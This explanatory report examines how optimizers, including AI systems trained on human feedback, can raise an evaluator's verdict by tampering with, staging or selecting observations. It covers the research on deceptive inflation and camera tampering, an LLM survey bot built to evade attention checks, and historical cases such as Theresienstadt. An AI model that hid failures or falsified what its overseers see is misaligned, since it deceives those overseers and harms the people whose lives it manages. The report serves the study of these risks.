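# Optimizing what a wellbeing evaluator observes instead of the lives it assesses

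## What a wellbeing evaluator sees and what it is meant to judge

A wellbeing evaluator is a person or machine-learning model that judges how well other people are doing. Care inspectors, social workers and statisticians who track life satisfaction all do this work. Hardly any of them observe people's lives directly. They rely on evidence such as footage, sensor readings, written reports and survey answers, which works well enough for most purposes. It works much less well when whoever is responsible for those lives benefits from a good verdict and can influence what the evaluator sees. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, are particularly interested in this situation because developers routinely train AI systems on verdicts about the systems' own behaviour.

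### From a life to a verdict

The underlying state is how the people being assessed are actually doing, whether or not anything records it. Instruments and reports convey part of that state to the evaluator, and whatever the evaluator receives is an observation. The evaluator forms a verdict from these observations. The optimizer is a system or institution that chooses actions that score well with the evaluator. Those actions change people's lives, and so change the underlying state.

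Suppose an AI system manages a care home. It writes the staff rota, orders the food, sets the heating and decides which residents get physiotherapy. It also runs the building's equipment, including the cameras, and sends out the questionnaires. The underlying state is the residents' actual condition, including who is in pain, who slept, and who has had nobody to talk to since the weekend. Cameras in the corridors and day room and fall sensors beside the beds record some of this. Care staff type notes at the end of each shift, and residents answer questions about how content they are. These records go to an evaluator outside the home, perhaps an inspector or a model that has learned to grade as inspectors do. The AI system receives the rating and adjusts how it runs the home to raise the next one.

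Some information is lost even when nobody cheats. The cameras do not cover the bedrooms. A tired carer writes "settled night" about a night that was only mostly settled, and a resident with dementia answers yes to every question. An evaluator can tolerate these losses because they do not depend on what the manager wants.

The manager, though, can raise its rating in two ways. It can improve the food and put another carer on nights, so that the residents fare better and the observations improve as a result. Or it can change what the cameras, sensors, notes and questionnaires record without making the residents better off. Nobody can tell from the rating which one it did.

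### How a verdict trains a system

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Training produces a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. The return is the total reward over a whole course of events, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

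In the textbook set-up, the reward depends on the state of the world itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this set-up. Nobody can supply such a reward for a care home, because no formula or meter gives the value of a resident's day. Developers of language models have the same difficulty with "a helpful answer", and they usually get around it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. People evaluate examples of what the system does, often by picking the better of a pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate those evaluations. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy toward behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The method is attractive because people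 can recognise good behaviour much more easily than they can write a rule for it.

Applied to the care home, the method would have inspectors compare the records of different weeks and mark the better one. A reward model would learn to predict their choices, and the manager would learn to produce weeks that the model scores highly.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that the term now covers several overlapping techniques, some of which skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on people's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also covers a variant in which a pre-trained AI system supplies the preferences. In both cases, the evaluator still judges from observations. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to the direct techniques and find the same problem, because the preferences still come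 from someone who has only the observations.

If evaluators see the full state, and pick the better of two cases more reliably the more the cases differ in quality, then enough comparisons determine the return of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues credit this result to Skalse and colleagues, and study what happens when evaluators see only part of the state, as is always the case in a care home.

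### Three failures

A bad home can get a good rating for quite different reasons, and the repairs have little in common.

Sometimes the evaluator misjudges accurate inputs. For example, an inspector at the end of a long day may miss a resident's weight loss even though it is in the notes. Casper and colleagues list common causes, including limited time, flagging attention and pay per example, which rewards haste. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries despite having no time limit, so haste is not the only cause. The obvious remedy is to use more careful evaluators or give them better help.

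In other cases the evaluator reads its inputs correctly, but the indicator is a poor one. If the rating depends heavily on falls, the manager can keep everyone in armchairs all day. The sensors then correctly record no falls, while the residents lose the strength to walk. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave several such pairs, including improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping that person live a good life. He expected machine learning to widen the gap in each pair, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that improve the measurable half. The remedy in these cases is a better indicator, or several.

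The rest of this report is about the remaining failure, in which the evaluator's inputs no longer reflect the state of the people being assessed. For example, a resident falls, but the record shows an uneventful night. Even if falls are an excellent indicator and the inspector judges well, the recorded number of falls no longer depends on whether people fall.

Two programming examples from Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, help distinguish tampering from poor indicators. Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests. A program may pass without always working as intended, which is a weakness of the indicator. A model that rewrites the tests so that they pass has changed the measurement itself. Roger and colleagues use "measurement tampering" for cases where a system subverts several measurements at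 once, so that together they indicate a good outcome that did not occur. They treat it as a special type of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a proxy without doing what its designers wanted.

In practice, the line between a weak indicator and a manipulated one blurs. Christiano's essay also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Reported crime is already a weak indicator, if only because many victims never go to the police. Once a police force begins to suppress complaints, as he predicts, the statistic also fails because the force is shaping the evidence about its own work. A useful test for telling the two problems apart is whether the optimizer's actions changed how the number is produced.

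An optimizer has three ways of doing this, and human institutions have used all of them. Tampering alters an instrument or its record so that it no longer reflects the underlying state, as when the manager replays an old night's footage. Staging arranges the people or place under observation so that a true recording misleads about what is not recorded, as when the manager moves the liveliest residents and most of the staff into the day room, where the cameras are. Selection passes on only some true observations, so that the sample misrepresents the whole, as when the manager forwards the questionnaires of contented residents and discards the others. Requiring proof that the footage is unaltered would expose the replayed night but not the staging in the day room, where the footage is genuine.

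### Why a perfect judge does not help

Even an evaluator that is patient, unbiased and right about everything that matters in old age can base its score only on what it receives. Suppose the residents sleep soundly one night. On another night, a woman falls in her bathroom and lies there until morning, while the manager silences the alert, fills the gap in the footage and completes the shift note itself. If the evaluator receives the same footage, sensor log and note from both nights, it must give both the same score. Casper and colleagues make the general point that when examples leave out part of the state of the world, how good an example is cannot be a function of what the evaluator is shown.

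Lang and colleagues model a human evaluator who forms a belief about which states could have produced the observations, then scores the observations by how good those states would be on average, weighted by that belief. In their running example, an AI assistant installs software and can send its error messages somewhere the user never looks. A log without errors might then mean that the assistant never tried the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. The user has to give the clean log the same score in both cases.

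A judge who knew about such tricks could trust clean records less, but this would also lower its trust in records from homes where the residents really did sleep well. Lang and colleagues find that the evaluator's scores would be right on average if it knew the optimizer's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences. They call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator with that knowledge could work out how the residents fare without any footage.

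The argument holds strictly only when the faked and genuine observations match completely. Most fakes contain errors, such as replayed footage with the wrong weather in the window or a shift note that mentions a carer who was on leave, and a sharper judge can catch these. How reassuring this is depends on how well the optimizer removes such errors.

### The Alignment Research Center's version

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, opens with the best-known statement of the worry. In its example, developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras "so they show happy humans regardless of what's really happening".

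The links are the same as in the care home, with the people who approve the footage as the evaluator and the planning algorithm as the optimizer. Here, though, the evaluator judges a forecast, before anyone has acted. The planner therefore doesn't need trial and error to find a trick, and it doesn't need ill will either. It ranks possible futures by how they will look to the evaluator, and a future with doctored cameras can rank very high.

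Christiano and colleagues mostly analyze the example of a diamond in a guarded vault, but they return to people in an appendix. Someone who sees footage of a contented crowd assumes that the AI met people's needs, that they went on living normal lives, and that working sensors recorded it. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage. The data may not come from the camera at all, or the camera's light detectors may have failed. The camera may be pointed at a moving picture of a person. It may be filming automata, or real people trained to act happy. The original people may even still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In the last four cases the camera works properly, and the deception is in the scene it films.

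In all these histories, according to the paper, the link between lives and footage is broken, so the screen could show almost anything. If it shows people going about their normal business, someone worked hard to make it look that way. That extra work is the best reason to hope that such deceptions can be detected.

They also limit the problem to questions that would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts, because they think that once it is debatable whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This means they don't need a theory of wellbeing. But the limit works better for catastrophes than for care homes, where lonely people commonly say on questionnaires that they are fine.

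An obvious response is to add more cameras and let them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it, because it may fail against a system that can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans, and because they think it is dangerous in itself to keep adding sensors as protection against one's own AI. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, an informal piece of fiction Christiano wrote some months earlier, in 2021, imagines how that might go. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors, so people begin to penalise any result that a later audit overturns. They install a hundred more cameras in case someone corrupts the link to one. These repairs work, but machines come to build the sensors and communication lines too, and eventually replace the incoming data with permanent good news while the people are dead or powerless. Christiano did not offer the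 story as a forecast, since in it alignment is harder and society copes better than he expected.

Casper and colleagues are more hopeful. They class the evaluator's partial view as a tractable problem, one that better practice within human feedback could address, but they class the fact that people can be misled as fundamental. The fallen woman and the replayed footage involve both problems. In the care home, the value of an added source of information depends largely on who controls it. The manager could also doctor the footage from another camera that it installs and maintains. It would be harder to deceive a daughter who phones her mother on a line the manager does not run, though she can speak for only one resident.

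## Altered instruments, staged scenes and selected records

People with a rating to protect were altering instruments, staging scenes and selecting records long before anyone worried about AI. Their cases are useful because courts, historians and auditors later worked out what had happened, so we can compare the record with the facts. The sample is biased because it includes only deceptions that someone noticed.

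### Cotton yarn in an air monitor

On 4 February 2016, an automatic air-quality station in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an, China, moved to the roof of a university building. It was one of 13 stations in the city certified by China's environment ministry, which had hired an outside company to maintain it and forbade unauthorised entry. According to a summary of the later court case, published on the United Nations environmental law portal InforMEA, an official named Li used the move to get a key and memorise the password to the monitors. He and several colleagues then repeatedly went in and stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling machines.

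The yarn filtered the air before the machines measured it. The software sent the unaltered readings every hour to the national monitoring centre, which published them live. A secure, digitally signed link between the station and the centre would still have delivered the low readings, because the interference happened before any measurement. The people of Chang'an breathed the same smog as before. The ministry used the figures to rank the air of 74 cities for February, March and the first quarter of the year, and reported the rankings to the State Council, China's cabinet.

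Comparison with nearby stations exposed the tampering. Between seven and ten in the evening on 5 March, the station's reading for PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) fell from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon its reading rose from 188 to 426 within an hour while the others barely changed, and two hours later it was 309, close to their 304. The jump looks as if somebody had just cleared the machine's airway, though this is a guess. The national centre noticed the low figures in a routine audit on 5 March. On Li's instructions, two of his colleagues went back on 7 and 9 March to delete the surveillance footage, but the suspicious readings were already in the centre's files, where Li could not reach them.

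The comparison worked because Li had the key to only one station. It would have shown much less if staff at the neighbouring stations had used yarn during the same hours.

Accounts of who ordered the tampering differ. Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) cites court documents in which the district's environment director, He Limin, told employees to do it. According to the court summary, he knew about it, did nothing, and asked only for a lower pollution index. He argued that this was not a crime. The court sentenced him to 19 months in prison, Li to 22 months and the other three defendants to 15 or 16. If the summary is right, the tampering could happen without an order from the top because a superior wanted a better number and didn't question how employees got it. The summary's dates for the break-ins, "March to June 2016",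 can't be right, because its own list of abnormal readings starts on 18 February, and Caixin Global's *Five Local Environment Officials Investigated on Allegations of Tampering With Air Quality* (2016) puts the officials in police custody from March.

Tampering also occurred in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, where the environment chief used cotton balls at a monitoring site in early 2016 and went to prison for 17 months, according to Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). The ministry had reported seven falsification cases in June 2015, according to Greenpeace's *Xi'an Environmental Protection Bureau caught tampering with air quality readings* (2016). These counts include only people who were caught, so they don't show how many stations had untampered instruments.

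### Answers from people who do not exist

Questionnaires measure how satisfied people are with their lives. The respondents are part of the instrument, so one way to tamper with it is to supply respondents.

People have gamed online surveys for years. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide trade in paid survey-taking, in which groups swap advice on getting into surveys and people buy and sell worker accounts. Much of what looked like bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English, and their answers were often bad enough to spot.

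For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a two-layer program that answers online surveys. The first layer reads the survey page, transcribes any video, and enters the answers with simulated reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The second is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in most experiments. It receives a persona (age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, drawn at random with weights based on census estimates) and has access to its earlier answers. A prompt of about 500 words instructs it to answer in character. Westwood tuned the prompt on two groups of questions, then left it unchanged, and ran each main experiment with 300 personas.

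Survey companies try to weed out careless people and crude bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. Westwood took 20 of these from published work and tested the program on each one 300 times. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. Another kind of check asks for something easy for a language model but hard for a person, such as reciting the Constitution or writing code in Fortran. The program declined 97.7% of these requests. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

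Its answers were also consistent with one another. Reported rent rose with income, and an 88-year-old persona with three children spent no time at children's sports events because hers were grown up. Some answers still showed signs of being artificial. The personas named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, far more than ordinary people would, and they refused outright to endorse two items on a scale measuring a taste for chaos.

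The altered air monitor in Xi'an still measured some air, but a fabricated questionnaire gives the evaluator a complete, plausible record that isn't based on anyone's life.

Whoever runs the program can also bias its answers. When Westwood added one sentence forbidding answers that reflected badly on China, the share of personas naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. A sentence favouring one political party moved presidential approval almost all the way up or down, but the personas reported the same party membership as before, so the sample would still have looked balanced. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average.

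Westwood did not test questions about wellbeing, but the method is not specific to politics. Suppose 1,000 real people rate their lives at 7.0 out of 10 on average, and somebody adds 50 invented people who answer 9 and otherwise look ordinary. The average rises to about 7.1. That is much less dramatic than flipping an election poll in which the candidates were nearly level, but it matters when officials look for changes of about that size between one year and the next, or differences between care providers. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) makes the broader point that public health officials, charities and city planners use online surveys to notice problems such as housing stress. An agent can fill in those surveys fluently without having any experience of housing to report.

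The evidence on how often this happens and how hard it is to catch is less alarming than Westwood's title. To save time, he generated the personas' answers with the language model alone and demonstrated the full process, including typing, separately. The 99.8% therefore describes the program's answers and is little evidence of how its behavior would look to a survey platform. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is far easier than remaining undetected in a managed panel, where a company tracks each member's identity, device and answers over time. They also complain that he withheld his code. He published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that enter them into a survey platform, but those scripts are the part their objection concerns. Their main point holds even though one of them works for Prolific,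 a company that sells such panels, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person to learn which tests real humans fail. They then gave the same survey to commercial and purpose-built AI agents. Five tests separated the humans from the agents well. The best one measured typing speed and evenness, number of keystrokes and patterns of pasting. Others included an instruction to give an unlikely answer, written in text that software can read but people can't see. Of the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Every commercial agent with a simple prompt failed at least one, as did every autonomous agent that ran on an improved version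 of Westwood's prompt. Some agents did better with human help.

On seven online platforms, failure rates ranged from 6.0% on Prolific, which is hard to distinguish statistically from the rate among people tested in person, to 41.0% on MTurk, Amazon's older marketplace. A failed test doesn't prove that an agent answered, since a person who looks up answers or pastes text can fail too. Still, the flagged respondents changed the results. MTurk respondents were much more tolerant of using AI to complete surveys than the verified humans were, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged answers.

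One agent passed the tests every time. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, but did not try to beat reCAPTCHA, a standard bot filter, out of respect for the terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make a living by using it.

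The other measurements support the same conclusion, with large differences between suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, funded by Prolific and using its detector, that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably containing machine-written text, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Surveys shared through open links can get a much higher share. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey on foot care that went online in September 2025. Its organisers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. A jump that large was easy to notice, but 30 extra responses might have gone into the analysis undetected.

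### A town prepared for visitors

Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech) was a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia where the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, confined deported Jews. It is the best-documented case of living conditions being staged for an outside evaluator.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first asked to visit Theresienstadt in September 1942, and Germany flatly refused, according to a historian's article on the ICRC's blog. Denmark had more leverage because Germany wanted quiet there, and Danish authorities insisted on seeing the 466 Danish Jews in the town. The Germans agreed in principle, postponed the visit five times, and then set it for 23 June 1944.

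According to *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, an account by the Terezín Initiative Institute on holocaust.cz, the SS prepared the Theresienstadt ghetto for the visit by ordering prisoners to mend the streets and lay a lawn with rose bushes on the central square, which Jews had previously not been allowed to enter. Shops, cafés, a bandstand, a playground and a school appeared, and workers renovated ground-floor rooms in the buildings along the visitors' planned route. In holocaust.cz's *The makeover of the Theresienstadt ghetto*, a prisoner remembers people bringing furniture, curtains and a carpet into his room all through one night, and flowers at half past five in the morning.

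The SS also deported 7,503 prisoners to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May to make the town look less crowded, according to *Theresienstadt*, an encyclopedia entry by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. On the day of the visit, the planners kept disabled prisoners and war veterans off the streets and told everyone else to wear their best clothes. They had inspected the route several times beforehand.

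The three delegates were two Danes, one from the foreign ministry and one from the Danish Red Cross, and Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor working for the ICRC. Their tour lasted about eight hours, including lunch. They walked past a school where nobody had ever taught a lesson. They saw a children's opera, a football match with a cheering crowd and a trial for theft, all staged to look like ordinary events. Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, whom the SS had assigned to play the mayor, also gave them falsified statistics on deaths and food rations.

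Most of what the visitors saw was physically there. The grass was real, the children really sang, and Rossel's 38 photographs were all genuine. Life in the town improved for a few weeks, and one survivor later called that summer "the best time we had in Terezín". Staging often has this effect, because the easiest way to make a place look pleasant for a day may be to make part of it pleasant. Conditions improved only as far as the preparations required, and some of the extra space came from sending 7,503 people to Auschwitz.

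Rossel reported that conditions appeared acceptable. He wrote that the SS left the Jews free to organise their own administration, and he called Theresienstadt a "final camp" from which people were not normally sent on. But trains had taken prisoners from there to Auschwitz five weeks earlier, and more than 18,000 others followed that autumn.

Rossel could not have checked this on the tour, because he could not leave the route and officials stayed with him throughout. The ICRC normally announced its visits to prisoner-of-war camps in advance, so its delegates expected some tidying up and relied on private interviews with prisoners to learn what it hid. Rossel got no private interviews at Theresienstadt. According to the ICRC's article, he spoke to no inhabitant except Eppstein, while the Czech institute's article says the delegates talked to the Danish prisoners but were cut off from everyone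 else. In both accounts, the SS had removed the one part of the procedure that it could not rehearse. Rossel had only a few months' experience, and none with civilian prisoners, but was sent because his senior colleagues were elsewhere.

Historians disagree about whether the performance fooled Rossel. According to the museum's entry, the inspectors were taken in despite hints such as a bruise under Eppstein's eye, partly because they had expected starving people and armed guards, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. The ICRC's historian argues that Rossel saw through the façade, citing his repeated astonishment in the report, his remark to his escorts that he was surprised the visit had faced so many obstacles when everything was in order, and his photograph of a concert audience in which some people have turned away from the orchestra towards the camera. This evidence is thin for such a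 confident reading. Irony is hard to establish in a document that follows a standard form, and the "final camp" sentence doesn't read like irony. Rossel refused to retract his report when the film director Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979.

For the purpose of an evaluation, it hardly matters which of them is right. Rossel's job was to describe what the Germans showed him, under headings such as housing and food, and a sceptical delegate who followed those instructions would have written much the same favourable report. The form had no place to record a suspicion that the whole town was staged. The ICRC had its own doubts, however, and in September 1944 it declined to publicise its delegate's impressions, partly because Germany might use them as propaganda, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*.

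The SS also wanted a permanent version, so in August and September 1944 a crew filmed prisoners in the improved parts of the town. The film's title presented it as a documentary about a Jewish settlement. Its viewers would have even less freedom than Rossel had, since they could not turn round or speak to anybody. When shooting ended, the SS deported most of the cast to Auschwitz-Birkenau. The film was not ready until the last weeks of the war, and it never reached a wide public.

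Forensic examination of the photographs or the film would have found nothing wrong with them. The evidence of the staging was in the deportation lists, in what thousands of prisoners knew, and in the conditions the Germans attached to the visit. An evaluator should have learned a good deal from the two years of refusals and five postponements before anyone arrived.

### Falls that never reached the ratings

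A nursing home can look safer without staging anything if it leaves falls out of its records. Americans can compare nursing homes on Care Compare, a government website that shows, among other things, how often residents fall and suffer a major injury. The federal agency that runs the site calculates this from assessments that the homes fill in about their own residents.

The inspector general of the US health department checked nursing homes' assessments against hospital bills in HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). Hospitals bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most older Americans, when they treat an injured resident, so a serious fall leaves a record that the nursing home did not write. Between July 2022 and June 2023, Medicare-enrolled residents had about 42,000 falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay,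 and homes left nearly 18,400 of them out of their assessments, as the Long Term Care Community Coalition, an advocacy group, summarises in LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025).

Specialists already knew this. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry had compared the homes' data with Medicare claims in a 2020 study. A 2023 report by the inspector general had found the same gap among patients receiving care at home, where 55% of the major-injury falls in hospital claims were missing or wrong in the patients' assessments, according to slides from LTCCC (2026).

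Under-reporting varied widely, which makes the published rates misleading for comparing homes. Homes in South Dakota left out 21% of these falls, and homes in Washington, DC, left out 64%. If two homes each had ten such falls and left them out at these rates, the first would show about eight and the second fewer than four, so the second would look twice as safe only because it reported less. If every home left out 43% of its falls, the published rates would all be too low, but a family could still tell which home was safer. For-profit homes, homes in chains and large homes left out the most.

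The bills show that falls are missing from the homes' reports, but not whether the homes left them out on purpose. The inspector general says only that homes "may have a disincentive" to report events that lower their scores. The pattern by ownership fits that explanation. But homes were also worse at reporting falls by short-stay residents, which could easily be an innocent mistake, since someone who leaves for hospital and never returns can drop out of the paperwork. Either way, families reading the website see the same wrong number, and a home that benefits from careless reporting has little reason to become more careful.

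A data set can leave out falls without anyone forging a document, breaking into a building or rehearsing a resident, and every fall it does include may be recorded accurately. But this kind of selection is close to tampering. If a form asks how many times a resident has fallen and a nurse enters zero after a fall that broke the resident's hip, that entry is false. "Selection" describes only the data set as a whole, as it appears on the website.

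The deception also cannot be detected from the assessments alone, because an omitted fall leaves the same record as no fall. It was found only because hospitals, which had their own reason to record the injuries, sent bills. The 43% therefore covers only part of the problem, because falls that the home treated itself, or that nobody treated, produce no hospital bill to compare with the assessments.

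### Cost, scale and traces

| Case | What it took | How far it reached | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn in the monitor, Xi'an | A key, a password, cotton, repeated visits | One station, for hours or days at a time | Readings at neighbouring stations |
| Invented survey respondents | $0.05 a survey in Westwood's estimate; $6.23 for the agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught | As many surveys as the operator can get accounts for | Typing patterns, invisible instructions, sudden surges |
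| Theresienstadt | Months of forced labour, a rehearsed route, mass deportation | One day's visit and a film | Witnesses and records outside the route |
| Unreported falls | Nothing | About 18,400 falls in a year | Hospital bills |

Staging is by far the most expensive method and leaves the most evidence, because many people have to take part and all of them know about it. Selecting records costs nothing, operates on the largest scale, and is visible only to someone who has a second, independent list. Physical tampering falls in between. The cotton was cheap, but each intervention affected only one machine and required someone to climb onto a roof.

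Of the four cases, there is direct evidence that AI has lowered the price only for fabricated survey answers. Westwood's figure of five cents is for a program that would now fail the better tests, and the $6.23 figure comes from one agent whose designer had inside knowledge, so the true cost of an undetected answer is uncertain within a wide range. Tchernichovski and Jacoby doubt that the higher cost will protect surveys for long, because the price of running AI agents has been falling quickly. They also note that operators can learn what to hide from every published set of tests.

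The cost argument has another weakness. Zhang and colleagues compare $6.23 with the dollar that a survey pays, which is the right comparison for someone trying to earn the dollar, but someone who wants a particular result may be willing to spend more. Even the hardest of Westwood's seven polls to flip needed only 52 fake respondents, or about $324 at $6.23 each, before the cost of building the agent and getting the accounts into the panel. Rothschild and colleagues are probably right that the accounts are the difficult part. But a care home manager, human or artificial, that sends out its own residents' questionnaires would not need any accounts and, having written the survey, would know every test in advance.

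Tchernichovski and Jacoby mention fake video as an active field but still expect fooling cameras and body sensors to remain expensive, though they give no figures. Software can't create a physical scene such as a rose garden, but it could presumably help plan a route past one. The nursing homes made 18,400 omissions without AI, so AI could hardly have made leaving records out easier. It might choose the omissions better, for instance by reporting just enough falls to avoid attention, but no such case has been documented yet.

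## Why training on partial observations rewards looking good

The inspector general who found the missing falls could not tell whether nursing homes had left them out on purpose. If a trained AI system manages a home, training on an evaluator's scores can produce such omissions without anyone intending them. This only requires that nights with missing entries score better than the same nights with full ones. Lang and colleagues worked out when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how far a better-informed training process could prevent it.

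### What training maximizes

Lang and colleagues write the evaluator's belief as B(s|o), the probability of a course of events s given the observations o. An inspector who reads an empty fall log might assign 90% probability to a night without falls and 10% to a fall that nobody wrote down.

The record's believed return is the average return under that belief. When the evaluator compares two records, it picks the one with the higher believed return with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two believed returns and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses.

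Suppose a fall scores −10 and a quiet night scores 0. The inspector's believed return is then −1 for an empty log and −10 for a log that mentions a fall. With β at 0.1, this 9-point gap means the inspector prefers the empty log 71% of the time. Standard training works backwards from the 71% to the 9-point gap and, because it assumes the inspector saw everything, treats that gap as the true difference between the two nights. The true difference is 10 points if the night with the empty log was quiet, and 0 if a resident fell and nobody wrote it down.

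With enough comparisons, training assigns every course of events a return that depends only on how its record looks. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average believed return. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, the optimal policy under this training is the one with the highest J_obs. Observations are deterministic when a given state always produces the same observation, though two different states may still look identical.

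They also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the system does. This excludes a system that simply tells the evaluator how things went. A fall log still fits if the log counts as part of the state. The manager changes the log by leaving out an entry, and the evaluator reads the log as it stands. Unlike the evaluator, the manager sees the whole state, so it knows about the fall.

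### A fall log in numbers

Suppose the following invented numbers apply to a single night in the care home. A fall subtracts 10 points. Proper care subtracts 2 and leaves a 10% risk of a fall, while neglect subtracts nothing and leaves a 40% risk. The evaluator knows how many points were deducted for care and reads the log. It accepts any logged fall as real, and when the log shows no fall, it believes one happened anyway with probability q.

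The true value of care is −3, made up of −2 for the cost and −1 for the risk of a fall. Neglect is worth −4, whether or not the log mentions the falls. The scores differ from these values. Under care, one night in ten has a logged fall and scores −10, and the other nine have a clean log and score −10q. Including the cost of care, the average score is −3 − 9q. Neglect with every fall logged scores −4 − 6q by the same method. A manager that neglects the residents and leaves every fall out of the log always scores −10q, because its log is always clean.

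| What the manager does | True value (J) | Score (J_obs) | Score at q = 0.1 | Score at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, falls logged | −3 | −3 − 9q | −3.9 | −6.6 |
| Neglect, falls logged | −4 | −4 − 6q | −4.6 | −6.4 |
| Neglect, falls left out | −4 | −10q | −1 | −4 |

Care is best for the residents, but training selects neglect with the falls left out of the log. The manager could also provide care and leave out the falls that still happen, which would score −2 − 10q. That is always 2 points worse than neglect with the same omissions, because care lowers the score by 2 points and can't improve a log that is already clean. The omissions therefore hide falls and also remove the manager's reason to prevent them.

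Neglect with omissions stays ahead at every q below 1, because a more suspicious evaluator also trusts honest logs less. A manager that provides good care has a clean log nine nights out of ten, so raising q lowers its score almost as much as it lowers the score of a manager that omits every fall. At q = 0.4 the evaluator correctly scores the neglectful manager at −4, since 40% of its clean logs do hide a fall. That manager still comes first, because the same suspicion lowers good care's score to −6.6. Once q passes one third, good care even scores worse than neglect with honest logs, which has fewer clean logs for the evaluator to mark down.

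Grading the logs by some other rule would not help either. If a clean log scores higher than a logged fall, the manager that always has a clean log beats the one that has a clean log nine times in ten. If it scores the same or lower, no manager gains by paying for care. Lang and colleagues give a small example with the same structure, in which training does not lead to the best policy whatever pattern of choices the evaluator makes.

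Information from outside the log would help. The evaluator in this example knows what the night cost, so it could treat clean logs from well-staffed and understaffed nights differently. If it fully trusted clean logs from well-staffed nights and thought that more than one in five clean logs from understaffed nights hid a fall, care would score best. The manager would still leave out the occasional fall, since that raises its score from −3 to −2, but the residents would get their care. This depends on staffing figures being harder to fake than the log. An outside count of falls would be better still.

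An evaluator given each manager's exact policy would use q = 0 for the honest manager and q = 0.4 for the neglectful one that hides falls, and would score both correctly. No single q used for every manager can score both correctly.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes in two directions. The overestimation error of a course of events is how far its believed return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short. Each error is zero when it doesn't apply. A policy's overestimation or underestimation error is the average of that error over the courses of events the policy produces.

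At q = 0.1, the neglectful manager that omits falls has a hidden fall on 40% of nights. The evaluator scores each of those nights −1, but they are worth −10, so the average overestimation error across all nights is 3.6. The evaluator also scores the quiet nights −1, but they are worth 0, so the average underestimation error is 0.6. The honest, caring manager has no overestimation error and an average underestimation error of 0.9.

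A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's. The term "deceptive inflation" rests on a philosophical definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. That definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a policy can meet it just because training selected it.

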